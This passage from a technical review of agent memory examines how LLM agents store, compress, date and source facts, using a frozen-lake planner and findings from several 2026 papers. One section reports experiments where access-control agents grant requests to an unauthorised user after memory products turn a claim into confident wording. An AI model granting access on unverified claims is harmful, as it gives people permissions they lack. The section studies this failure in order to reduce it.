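Agents that have to notice a change for themselves do worse. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) altered computer-terminal tasks so that an assumption behind a successful solution no longer held, though the tasks could still be solved. The agents often saw evidence of the change but didn't identify its cause or revise their strategy. A stored fact that states the conclusion directly could help, but the agent would have to write it first.

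When the rules change, an agent may find it easier to learn that a new key matters than that a familiar action now has the opposite effect. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes the rules of an environment partway through, either by replacing the factors that affect the outcome or by reversing the effect of one factor. In 17.7% of episodes, agents noticed both replacements but missed the reversal. They did the opposite in only 4.1%.

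A model may fail to use information in its prompt even without a contradiction. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models on 4×4 and 5×5 grids whose positions were named with arbitrary words. The models could form an internal representation of the layout from a random walk across the grid, but they didn't reliably use it to learn a new rule. Coordinates make the layout of the lake much easier to follow, since moving "down" from (0,0) adds one to the first number and leads to (1,0). A fact memory about rooms with ordinary names would not have this advantage.

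### Changing one fact on the lake

The lake allows a simple test of a single fact. After episode 0, LWM-Planner's memory contains only "(1,0) is a hole". An experimenter can edit this sentence, put the agent back on the start tile and record its next move. The experimenter also has to clear the recent history and the set of known terminal observations, because either could reveal the real hole.

The expected scores below use the planner's formula and assume that the simulator predicts ice on any tile the memory doesn't mention.

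| Memory | Score for down | Score for right | Expected move |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(1,0) is a hole" | −1.02 | 0.89 | Right |
| "(0,1) is a hole" | 0.89 | −1.02 | Down |
| "(3,0) is a hole" | 0.89 | 0.89 | Tie |
| A row of symbols | 0.89 | 0.89 | Tie |
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.89 | Tie |

The top two rows give the most useful comparison because their memories differ only in the coordinates. If the agent moves right when its memory contains "(1,0) is a hole" and down when it contains "(0,1) is a hole", the content of the entry determines the move. In the second case the agent walks into the real hole, as an agent faithful to its memory should when the stored fact is false.

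Other results would point to different problems:

- **Right both times.** The agent may have learned about the real hole from something the experimenter forgot to clear, or any warning about a hole may make it move right. If it also moves right with "(3,0) is a hole", the second explanation is more likely.
- **Down both times.** The entry doesn't control the move. If the simulator still predicts ice at (1,0) after reading that it is a hole, the model has ignored or misread the fact. If it predicts a fall, the fault lies in a later step of the planning.
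- **Down with "(1,0) is a hole" and right with "(0,1) is a hole".** The agent uses the entry but takes the horizontal coordinate first. A reader who takes the row first would misunderstand every entry whose two coordinates differ.

A test on one board isn't enough, because an agent may prefer one direction when scores are equal. The experimenter should repeat the test on many boards and from different tiles, and record the simulator's predictions as well as the moves. Placing the edited fact among 50 or 200 others would show whether the agent still uses it in a long list. Running the same edits on ReAct with facts would show whether the search makes the agent more faithful to its stored facts.

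A second version could test a fact that contradicts what the model would normally predict, such as "Moving down from (0,0) leads to (0,1)". The experimenter would check whether the simulator predicts (0,1) or the usual (1,0). If the agent used new hole positions but not this fact, a person could edit the list to correct its map but not to teach it an unusual rule.

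## What a set of facts must preserve for good decisions

An agent that uses every fact in its memory can still choose badly if the memory omits something the decision depends on. No list can hold everything about an environment, so some omissions are unavoidable. Holt and colleagues motivate the design of LWM-Planner with reinforcement learning theory about which omissions are harmless.

### Situations and descriptions

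A state abstraction maps each situation to a description, and the agent has to treat all situations with the same description alike. On the frozen lake, a situation consists of the hidden map and the agent's tile. The observation "You are at (0,1) on ice" is a very coarse description because it is the same on every map with ice at that tile. The agent should move down next on some of those maps and right on others. Treating situations alike when they call for different actions is called state aliasing. Adding "(0,2) is a hole" to the description reduces aliasing by ruling out every map on which the agent can safely move right.

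The strictest standard for a harmless grouping is bisimulation. Two situations s₁ and s₂ are bisimilar if, for every action a,

- the immediate reward is the same: R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)
- the probability of reaching each group of situations is the same: P(group | s₁, a) = P(group | s₂, a)

The second condition is about groups, so the two situations can lead to different places if those places also share a description. An agent that knows only the description can then predict future rewards as well as one that knows the exact situation.

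On the 4×4 board, changing (2,0) from a hole to ice would make no difference to the agent. The tile has holes on three sides and the edge on the fourth, so the agent can't get there without falling in first. It can't reach the holes at (0,3), (3,0) and (3,1) either. The agent only needs to know about the other five holes, which all border the safe route. Because the game guarantees a path, the agent can infer from those five that every tile on the route is ice.

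LWM-Planner fell into all five. The model guessed exactly the four unreachable holes, including (2,0) after episode 11, so its guesses were irrelevant to anything that could happen to the agent.

Exact bisimulation is often too strict to be useful. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that exact bisimulation cannot simplify an environment in which no two situations are exactly alike. Approximate bisimulation allows rewards and transitions within a group to differ slightly. The largest such difference is the abstraction error, written ε_sim.

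### Dynamics, action values or only the best action

A memory can meet weaker standards than bisimulation and still support good decisions. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares five standards. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards. The table follows the summary in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman). An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action first.

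| What situations with the same description must share | Is the best plan based on the descriptions always optimal? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Yes |
| The value of every action, whatever the agent does afterwards | Yes |
| The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action | No |

A grouping that meets one of these standards also meets every lower one, according to a theorem restated in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The lower standards allow larger groups and therefore shorter memories.

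The last standard fails because a planner has to compare values. Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms, and the best action in each is to open a chest. The chest in room A holds 10 coins and the one in room B holds 1, but there are 2 more coins on the way to room B. Room A is better, by 10 coins to 3. If the agent's description merges the rooms because they share a best action, a planner that averages over them values each chest at 5.5 coins and chooses room B for the 2 extra coins. LWM-Planner also chooses by comparing predicted scores, so a memory of best actions alone wouldn't be enough for it.

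A short memory can also fail when the task changes. Walsh and colleagues tested this in a small grid world whose situations have four variables: two coordinates, a color and a counter. The agent can change the color, with a penalty that depends on the current color. To preserve the value of every action, a description of the situation had to include both coordinates and the color. To preserve only the best action and its value, it needed just the coordinates, since the best plan never changes the color. To preserve the best action alone, it needed just the horizontal coordinate. When the researchers kept only the horizontal coordinate in new versions of the world, planning gave suboptimal results.

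The same would happen on the lake if the game swapped the start and the goal. A memory of the best move on each tile would send the agent in the wrong direction, and a memory of each tile's value would rank the tiles in the wrong order. The facts about holes would still be true, and the agent could use them to plan a route to the new goal.

The model happened to write LWM-Planner's list as descriptions of tiles, so the list also suits other tasks on the same lake. LWM-Planner requests new facts only to improve predictions in the current game.

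### Keeping only the distinctions that matter

The idea of fitting an agent's memory to its rewards long predates language models. *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) describes an agent that starts with a few internal states and splits one only if the split helps it predict future reward. The agent therefore builds only as much memory as its task requires, which may be far less than it would need to model everything it can perceive. *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (McCallum, 1995) presents a later method that uses short-term memory to tell apart states that look the same, and statistical tests to separate real structure from noise.

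LWM-Planner applies a similar criterion, but on the evidence of a single episode and without a statistical test.

Holt and colleagues also appeal to the information bottleneck, a general principle for compressing data. If X is the full situation, Z its description and Y the thing to predict, such as future reward, the aim is to minimise

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises detail, the second rewards useful detail, and β sets the exchange rate between them. On the lake, "(2,0) is a hole" adds detail but reveals nothing about future reward, so a good compressor should drop it. However, bits measure how well the description predicts an outcome, and they don't depend on how good or bad that outcome is.

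A criterion based on decisions takes the stakes into account. In *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), a group of histories C may share one memory state, with a tolerance of ε, exactly when there is an action a such that

Δ(h, a) ≤ ε for every history h in C

where Δ(h, a) is the reward the agent loses by choosing a instead of the best action for h. Checking the histories in pairs isn't enough. Suppose a room has three exits, and a different one is deadly on each of three maps. Any two maps have a safe exit in common, but no exit is safe on all three.

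Similar wording is a poor guide to which memories an agent can merge. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the same paper found a correlation of only 0.103 between how similar pieces of text were and whether they were compatible as evidence for an answer. Retrieval by description recovered 66% of the evidence the agent needed, while the paper's decision-based method recovered 83%. But finding the best grouping for a fixed number of memory states is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case.

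### The value-loss bound

Holt and colleagues connect the quality of a fact memory to the agent's performance with this bound:

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≲ 2ε_sim/(1 − γ) + ε_plan + C·δ_model/(1 − γ)²

The left side is the reward that an agent starting in situation s can expect to lose compared with a perfect agent. The right side adds up three sources of loss:

- **Abstraction error (ε_sim)** arises when the memory gives different situations the same description.
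- **Planning error (ε_plan)** is the gap between the agent's plan and the best plan in its own world model.
- **Model error (δ_model)** is the simulator's error in predicting a single step, compared with a perfect model that uses the same descriptions. C is a constant that they leave unspecified.

The discount γ appears because an error can recur at every later step, and the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). The abstraction error counts twice, once for misjudging the best possible plan and once for misjudging the agent's own. The model error has a squared factor because a wrong prediction can put the simulated agent in the wrong place, where all its later rewards may also be wrong.

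With LWM-Planner's discount of 0.99, the abstraction error is multiplied by 200 and the model error by 10,000 times C. The value of a situation on the lake lies between −1 and 1, so no agent can lose more than 2. The bound is therefore informative only if the abstraction error is below 0.01 and, when C is 1, the model error is below 0.0002.

One missing hole makes the bound useless. Suppose a memory doesn't distinguish a map with a hole at (3,2) from one with ice there. The reward for moving down from (2,2) then differs by 1 between the two maps, so the abstraction error is at least 1 and the first term is at least 200. The bound is also loose because it assumes an episode can go on forever. With the lake's limit of 24 steps, the discounted sum is about 21 instead of 100, but the abstraction error would still have to be below 0.05 for the bound to be useful.

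Holt and colleagues present the bound "only as design motivation" and state that they neither estimate nor optimise its terms. They also acknowledge that the abstraction and model errors are hard to measure in practice. So it doesn't guarantee anything about LWM-Planner, and the agent's results don't test the bound.

They also suggest that a smaller set of descriptions lets an agent learn an accurate model from less experience. That is plausible, but the standard guarantees for learning a model can't simply be combined with those for abstraction, as Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*. One difficulty is that the real situation behind a description can depend on what the agent did earlier, so the agent's observations are not independent samples.

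The bound still helps separate the causes of failure. A deeper search can reduce the planning error, but it can't recover a distinction that the memory has lost. This fits the results on the small lake, where more search without facts didn't help.

### Where the theory and the agent differ

In the theory, the facts for each situation are all the statements in a fixed vocabulary that are true at that moment. LWM-Planner uses one list of facts that stays the same for the whole episode, and it describes each situation by combining this list with the current observation. The list therefore helps the agent distinguish between hidden maps, but not between moments in the same episode.

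That is no problem on the lake, where the map never changes and the observation gives the agent's position. It could be a problem in CrafterMini, the game about making an iron pickaxe, because collecting wood from a tree turns its tile to grass. A fact such as "there is a tree at (1,2)" then becomes false. The agent sees only its own tile and the four around it, so from further away it has to rely on its recent history. That history holds 51 observations and actions, or about 25 steps, while an episode can last 100. Once the wood collection drops out of the history, the prompt may still contain the outdated fact, with no record that the tree is gone.

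A memory that changes during the episode avoids this problem. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace the agent's full history with a short state, which a program updates after every step:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

The program φ takes the previous state, the new observation and the last action, so it could delete the tree as soon as the agent had used it. A language model helps search for a good program in advance, but the program then runs without further model calls. Using the program reduced the agent's average input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld. People can read the program to see what it keeps and discards. But it tracks what happens within an episode, so it doesn't replace a list that carries knowledge from one episode to the next.

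The theory's ideal set contains every true statement in its vocabulary, so if "(3,2) is a hole" is missing, (3,2) is not a hole, whereas its absence from LWM-Planner's list means only that no hole has been recorded at that tile. A simulator that predicts ice on unlisted tiles treats LWM-Planner's list as if it were complete.

### Deleting a hole beside the usual route

Suppose the agent knows the whole board, then loses the entry "(3,2) is a hole" from its memory. At (2,2), moving right is optimal whether (3,2) is a hole or ice. By the decision criterion, the two maps can share a description, so forgetting the hole is harmless for an agent that always moves right from there. It still reaches the goal in six moves and scores 1 in every episode.

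But LWM-Planner is not certain to move right. Without the entry, both moves probably get the same score, as in episode 5, when the agent moved down and fell although it already knew the safe route. A memory can contain enough information for a good decision, and the planner may still not make it.

If the model breaks the tie by proposing the move right first, nobody notices the loss. It could matter much later, for example when a developer switches to a model that lists the moves in a different order, or when the ice at (2,3) melts and the agent needs another route.

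Holt and colleagues define a measure of aliasing in an appendix, but report no values for it. It would miss this loss too. It measures how much the agent's actual returns vary between situations with the same description. If the agent always goes right at (2,2), it earns the same return on both maps, so the measured aliasing is zero. The bound's first term for the same omission is at least 200. The real loss is 0 if the agent goes right and 1.99 if it goes down, and we can't tell from either the measured aliasing or the bound's term which way it will go.

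### A rare and costly hazard

Average scores can hide an omission even when it leads to a large loss. Suppose that the ice at (2,3) melts in one of every 500 episodes, that the agent can observe this from (2,2), and that the penalty for a fall is 20 points instead of 1. When the ice melts, an agent that remembers the hole at (3,2) knows that both ways forward are closed, so it stays on safe ice until the episode ends. An agent that has lost this fact moves down and falls. When the ice doesn't melt, both agents go right and reach the goal.

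| | With the fact | Without the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Return in each of 499 ordinary episodes | 1 | 1 |
| Return when the ice has melted | 0 | −20 |
| Average return | 0.998 | 0.958 |
| Episodes that reach the goal | 99.8% | 99.8% |

One fall cancels out twenty successes, but falls are so rare that they lower the average score by only 0.04. A run of 300 steps, the length that Holt and colleagues use, contains about 50 episodes. The ice has a 90% chance of never melting in that time, and then both agents get identical scores. Even across ten such runs, the chance that it never melts is 37%. A researcher would need roughly 2,100 episodes, or 42 runs, to distinguish the two averages with 95% confidence.

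The difference doesn't show up in the success rate, because neither agent can reach the goal once the ice has melted. Chittepu and colleagues consider a memory sufficient if the agent's average task success stays close to what it achieves with its full history. By that standard, the memory without the fact is as good as the one with it. In their experiments, success with the short state was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). That is good evidence that the programs preserve ordinary performance, but it can't rule out the loss of a fact that matters in one episode out of 500.

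The information bottleneck has the same weakness. An event that happens once in 500 episodes, such as a fall, carries about 0.02 bits of information per episode, so a fact that helps predict it can't score higher than that. This limit is the same whether the fall loses the agent 20 points or 2,000.

Measuring worst-case loss instead of average loss would reveal the omission, because the worst-case loss here is 20 points. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* uses worst-case loss in its main results. But an agent that had to guard against every worst case might need far more facts than fit in its prompt.

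Holt and colleagues list removing a rare but critical fact among their typical failures. They suggest pruning facts by usefulness and always keeping a minimum number. But if usefulness means better predictions of the latest episode, "(3,2) is a hole" scores zero in 499 out of 500 episodes. Keeping a minimum number of facts wouldn't protect this one either.

A more direct test would put the agent at (2,2) with the ice at (2,3) already melted, and a single episode would show whether it still knows about the hole. But someone has to think of testing that situation, and a person reading a list that no longer mentions (3,2) has no reason to.

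## What a short factual sentence leaves out

A memory can also lose information while keeping every entry, because the model can drop details when it writes a fact as a short sentence. For example, "(1,0) is a hole" gives a location and what is there, but leaves out the conditions under which this is true, when it was true, how certain the model was, and whether the agent observed the hole or the model inferred it.

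### Short claims and claims that stand alone

People who check texts written by language models often split a text into atomic facts and look for evidence for each one. This shows them exactly which part is wrong, but here too, a very short claim may not contain enough information to check.

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim identifies her only by name, a document about another Ann Jansson can make it look true. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this mistake. Also adding her date of birth and club would make the claim harder to verify, because few documents about her mention them.

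"Molecular Facts: Desiderata for Decontextualization in LLM Fact Verification" calls a claim molecular if it has only one meaning when read alone and adds as little as possible to achieve that. The paper tests the idea on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the claims with three different prompts. A program then decided whether Wikipedia supported each claim, and its decision counted as correct only if it relied on the article about the right person.

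| Version of the claim | Average length in words | Correct decisions | Correct decisions on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Strict prompt about adding context | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Loose prompt about adding context | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |

The shortest claims did worst, especially when Wikipedia didn't support them. The loose prompt gave the best overall accuracy, but 14 of 25 sampled rewrites from it contained unnecessary detail, compared with 6 of 25 molecular claims. Such detail can make a true claim look false if the evidence doesn't mention it. In a separate test with evidence written to omit these details, this happened to 1.7% of claims with the strict prompt and 9.6% with the loose one.

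To stand alone, "(1,0) is a hole" would need to be written as something like "On the 4×4 board with random seed 0, counting rows first, (1,0) is a hole at the start of every episode." LWM-Planner can leave out most of these words because each planning prompt includes the environment description and introduces the list of facts with the words "at beginning of episode". This works as long as the entries stay under that heading. If someone copies "(1,0) is a hole" into the memory for another board, it may be false there, and nothing in it shows which board it came from.

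A heading can't supply a condition that applies to only one entry. Suppose an agent in a household game tries to take a mug while carrying a plate, and fails. The model might write "Taking the mug fails." Like "moving down leads to a hole", this is too general but predicts the episode perfectly, so LWM-Planner's filter could accept it. The agent may then never learn that it could have taken the mug with empty hands.

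Holt and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They say it is more useful to record that an action causes failure if some precondition holds than to record only that it leads to failure, but they leave such conditional facts to future work. Asking the model for conditions would not be enough, because a single refusal could have been caused by the plate, the agent's position or something that happened earlier. To find out which, the agent would have to try again with one of these changed, as Holt and colleagues also suggest.

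### Wording that sounds more certain than the evidence

A short sentence can also turn a doubtful claim into a definite one. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how this affects decisions. In the test, an agent controls access to an organisation's resources, with four levels of clearance: viewer, editor, admin and owner. It can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it can't reliably determine the person's clearance. Alice is a viewer, but the agent's memory contains a claim that she is an admin.

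The table shows the percentage of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted. An agent that believes the claim could wrongly grant at most 81% of them, because the rest were either allowed for viewers or forbidden even to admins.

| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
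| Same claim, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Same claim, attributed to the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models responded much more to how certain a claim sounded than to where it supposedly came from. "Probably" made a large difference, but "reportedly" made almost none. In 18 of the 19 cases where Sonnet granted a request based on a claim worded with "reportedly", it wrote in its reasoning that nobody had verified the clearance. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the lack of verification.

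In a further test, Alice was an admin but the memory falsely described her as a viewer. All three models in that test denied every request she was entitled to make, so the models weren't simply inclined to grant requests.

Kwon also tested whether memory products produce such confident wording. Two of them, mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to extract facts from conversations, and both turned messages about Alice into flat statements such as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Kwon describes the original messages as hedged, but none of the five published versions of those messages expresses doubt. One reads "Alice was promoted to admin last week, so her clearance is admin now." The products removed the casual tone and the fact that a user had made the claim.

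A smaller test of Zep, which stores facts in a graph, gives better evidence that doubt disappears. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a flat statement for 11 of 12 people, but did not do this with "probably" for any of the 12.

A store that saved each message word for word helped only Sonnet, which wrongly granted no requests when using it. The other four models granted the same 72% of requests as they did with mem0's version.

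Kwon tried several remedies:

- **An "unverified" tag.** Beside mem0's confident sentence, the tag reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Beside the original message, it reduced them to 6% or less for four models, but Qwen still granted 72%.
- **An instruction to distrust the memory.** This stopped the wrong grants, but the agent then escalated every request, even when the memory was correct.
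- **A second source.** With access to a reliable staff directory, all three models in this test made every decision correctly.
- **A prompt to preserve doubt when extracting facts.** Wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and escalations rose from 35% to 70%. The agent could still act on statements that had been confident from the start.

These figures come from scenarios that Kwon constructed, so they don't measure how often such mistakes happen in real use. The second source also worked well partly because it was always right.

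On the frozen lake, LWM-Planner would have more trouble using a doubtful fact than Kwon's agents, which could pass a difficult decision to someone else. LWM-Planner has to move, and its simulator would treat "(0,3) is probably a hole" as either a certain fall or certain ice, so a confidence label alone wouldn't help.

### When the fact was true

A fact can be certain when the model writes it and become false later. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an admin, but she lost that clearance in a conversation that the memory products never processed. Both products kept the old promotion on record, and Sonnet then granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When the same conversation included the change, both products updated their records and Sonnet granted none.

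LangMem stored the sentence "Alice was promoted to admin last week." The sentence has no date to count from, so the meaning of "last week" shifts as the record gets older. mem0 had worked out an approximate date, but the agent still relied on the outdated record. The date of a promotion doesn't show whether the person still has the role, so the memory would also need the date when someone last confirmed that they did.

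*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, a 2026 paper on agents that use tools, points out that benchmarks tend to miss this problem because they test whether a memory is correct when the agent writes or recalls it, not whether it is still safe to act on.

Age alone is a poor guide to which facts are out of date. On the lake, a hole recorded a hundred episodes ago is still there, but in a household where people move things, "the mug is on the desk" may be wrong an hour later. *TRACE* (2026) therefore compares old statements with new observations. One step proposes many pairs that might conflict, and a second reads the original observations in order and decides whether the old statement can still be current. For example, an existing itinerary still stands if a traveller mentions trains, but if the traveller changes destination, a recommendation for the old one no longer applies, though it was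 correct at the time. This method is more reliable than an expiry date but requires many comparisons.

LWM-Planner's entries have no dates. Holt and colleagues list outdated facts among the agent's typical failures and suggest giving contradicted facts less weight and checking them again in the next episode. The agent can check in a few steps whether a mug is still on the desk, but checking whether (1,0) is still a hole ends the episode if it is.

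### Guesses that look like observations

After episode 7, the model added holes at (0,3), (3,0) and (3,1), which were correct guesses about tiles the agent had never visited. These guesses can't have improved any prediction for that episode, and the agent can't test them in any later episode because other holes block every route to these tiles. If the model had wrongly written that all three tiles were ice, later episodes couldn't have exposed the error either.

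The guesses don't affect the agent, but they could mislead a person who maintains the memory. Suppose a developer discovers that tiles off the path have a 50% chance of being holes, not 90% as the environment description says. The chance that all three guesses are right falls from 73% to 12.5%, while the holes that the agent fell into are as certain as before. The developer should remove the guesses and keep the observations, but the list doesn't show which are which.

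A record of where each entry came from would solve this:

| Entry | Basis | Last observed |
|---|---|---|
| "(1,0) is a hole" | The agent fell in | Episode 0 |
| "(0,1) is ice" | The agent stood there | Episode 7 |
| "(0,3) is a hole" | Inferred, probably from the density of holes | Never |

The "probably" in the last row is unavoidable, because LWM-Planner doesn't keep the model's reasoning with the fact.

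In the lake game, a simple program could separate most guesses from observations. Each observation contains the coordinates of the agent's tile, so the program could search the saved episodes for the coordinates in a fact, such as "(0, 3)". This is much harder in a household game, where a fact may combine several observations and word them differently.

### Keeping a link to the source

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each entry with the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the agent derived the entry, its confidence, and any later changes. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), observes that typical agent logs lack even the source and time, so keeping the logs is not always enough to reconstruct where a fact came from.

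Adding source information to each fact takes up space in the prompt. LWM-Planner's sample configuration allows 1,500 tokens for facts in each planning prompt, and the memory holds up to 200 facts, which leaves 7.5 tokens per fact when the memory is full. "(1,0) is a hole" uses about that many. If source information tripled the length of every entry, only a third as many would fit. The program could store this information outside the prompt, but then the simulator wouldn't receive it and would treat guesses and observations alike.

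*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes WikiTrace, a memory that takes the second approach. It keeps every episode unchanged and writes a summary of each one. It also stores each lesson as a separate document that records what to do, when this applies, which episode it came from and whether that episode succeeded. The agent can follow links from the lesson back to the summary and the full episode.

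In one ALFWorld example, an agent's memory contained the lesson that a task involving a lamp was finished once the object was next to the lit lamp. The episode that the lesson came from contradicted this, and an agent that followed the lesson failed a task it could solve without any memory. Rereading the episode would have exposed the mistake, which can't be detected from the lesson alone.

WikiTrace never changes or deletes a lesson, which keeps the links intact but lets redundant and conflicting lessons pile up. The agent has to decide which lesson applies.

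Links to the source help only if the agent follows them. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), the model answers from summaries when they contain the answer explicitly, and starts a slower search when they are ambiguous or don't cover the question. This saves time, but an entry such as "(0,3) is a hole" is explicit even if it was a guess, so the model would have no reason to check the source.

When a memory doesn't have room for both the evidence and the conclusion, the evidence can be more useful. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), Kwon compared memories of equal size with different contents, then told the model about an error and measured whether it could work out the right answer. Models that had kept only a wrong conclusion tended to repeat it, while models with an empty memory declined to answer. Models could correct errors when they had kept the source instead of the conclusion, provided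 that the source was short and easy to identify. An episode on the lake meets that condition because it takes at most 24 steps, but a long episode in an office system may not.

Other designs store observations and inferences separately. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) keeps facts tied to a source in one store and inferred experience, which the agent may revise, in another, and claims that this prevents mistaken inferences from corrupting the facts. That holds only if every entry goes into the right store, and a model that writes a guess as a plain fact could easily store it as one.

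*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) requires every model-generated claim to have at least one source. This is a useful minimum, but a link doesn't prove that the source supports the claim. For example, a model could write "(0,3) is a hole" after episode 7 and link the claim to that episode. The claim would pass the check even if the episode contained no evidence about that tile.

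### Withdrawing an entry and whatever depends on it

Holt and colleagues write that real deployments may need ways to validate and retract facts. Deleting a false entry is easy, but the model may have used it to infer other entries. *PACMI* (2026) handles this with an idea from classical AI, the truth maintenance system, which Doyle described in 1979. Such a system stores the reasons for each belief. When it withdraws a belief, it also withdraws any others left without a reason.

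On the lake, "(1,0) is a hole" implies that (0,1) is ice. If a model had written both entries after episode 0 and the first turned out to be false, the program would also withdraw the second. After episode 1, the program would keep the second entry, because the agent had by then stood on (0,1) and the entry no longer depended on the first.

A variant that de Kleer published in 1986 labels each belief with the sets of assumptions behind it. The label on the guess about (0,3) would include the assumption that 90% of the tiles off the path are holes. A developer who corrected that figure could find every guess that relied on it.

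The reasons are hard to get right. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a checker that finds every recorded dependent of a withdrawn claim and no others, but it can't find unrecorded dependencies. In PACMI, a language model has to infer from the text how new evidence affects old memories. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* also uses a model to extract the reasons, and that model sees only part of the memory at a time, so it could miss a reason stored elsewhere. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) adds a check for other support before revising an entry, but acknowledges that wrong judgements about dependencies still lead to missed or unnecessary revisions.

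An agent could avoid these judgements by recording everything the model read when it wrote an entry. *MemShift* (2026) found that such a record only approximates what the entry really depends on. For LWM-Planner the approximation would be very poor, because each request for new facts includes the whole list, so every new entry would appear to depend on every earlier one. Withdrawing "(1,0) is a hole" would cast doubt on almost the entire memory, even though the agent had itself visited most of the tiles recorded there. The record would also leave out anything the model drew from its training.

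## What is lost when the memory is compressed and rewritten

LWM-Planner can also lose true entries. A model call shortens the list, a cap limits the number of entries, and a token budget limits how much of the list goes into each prompt.

### The compression call

If compression is on, the program sends the language model the whole list, including the new facts, and the environment description after each episode. The program prompts the model to remove duplicates and anything already in the description, and to copy the remaining facts "verbatim". The sample list in the prompt includes `hole_at(1,1)` and `hole_at(row=1,col=1)`, which mean the same thing but which a string comparison would treat as different.

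Holt and colleagues describe this step more loosely elsewhere. In an appendix, they also let the model merge facts and drop any that a more general fact covers. In the main text, they have it remove "overly specific information", but every useful fact about the lake is specific.

Merging several entries into one rule can be harmless, or it can introduce a serious error. On the 4×4 board, the rule "All tiles off the safe route are holes" is true and could replace nine entries, as long as the route itself stays on the list. "Column 3 is all holes except the goal" is almost as accurate, but it is wrong about (2,3), which is on the only safe route, so an agent that believed it would never reach the goal.

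The model returns a new list that replaces the old one, and no step in the pseudocode compares the two. If the model omits a fact, that fact is lost. Even a low error rate would add up, because the call repeats after every episode. If the model copied each entry correctly 99.9% of the time, a list of 200 entries would lose about 10 of them in 50 episodes. At 99%, it would lose about 79. Holt and colleagues don't report how many facts compression removed or compare the agent with and without compression.

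The log from the lake shows no such losses. After episode 7, the list contained all 16 different facts the model had written. Only the older copy of "(3,2) is a hole" was missing, and a simple string comparison would have removed that. The list also still contained "(0,0) is the start" and "(3,3) is the goal", which repeat the environment description. So either compression was switched off or the model didn't follow the prompt.

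### The entry cap and the token budget

When the memory reaches its limit of 200 facts, redundant facts are supposed to be removed first, and then presumably the oldest. On the lake, the oldest fact is "(1,0) is a hole", which the agent needs on the first move of every episode. A 4×4 board doesn't produce 200 facts, but a large household might, and its oldest facts would tend to be about the things the agent meets first. Holt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may forget old facts that are still crucial.

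Each planning prompt has a budget of 1,500 tokens for facts. If a prompt is too long, the program first shortens the recent history and then leaves out the facts that improved predictions least. These facts stay in the memory, but the simulator doesn't receive them. A person reading the memory could find "(3,2) is a hole" and expect the agent to avoid that tile, while the agent planned as if the entry didn't exist. A reader needs to see the prompt to know which facts the agent had.

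Holt and colleagues acknowledge that the memory can lose a rare but critical fact. Such a loss may hardly affect the average score, as the melting ice example showed.

### What repeated rewriting does to lessons

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when a model keeps rewriting its memory. They studied lessons, not atomic facts, and compared three schedules for turning episodes into lessons, a step they call consolidation:

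- The model received all the episodes at once.
- The model received the episodes for one type of task at a time, and the researchers joined the results.
- The model received the episodes in small batches and updated its memory after each batch. They call this streaming, and it is what an agent in use would have to do, because its experience arrives gradually.

In ALFWorld, streaming scored 17 to 38 points lower than giving the model the whole pool at once. Separating task types gave better results than mixing them.

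More experience didn't always help either. In ScienceWorld, the agent's score rose for about 20 updates and then fell until the hundredth, sometimes to below its score without memory. In WebShop, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory, a method that extracts reusable procedures, scored 0.64 with a memory built from 8 examples. With a memory built from 128, it scored 0.20, the same as with no memory.

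In another experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote a good memory for ALFWorld, and a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, continued to update it. Three agents then did worse with the updated memory. This is weaker evidence against rewriting itself, because GPT-5-nano was much less capable than GPT-5.4.

### What the 54% means

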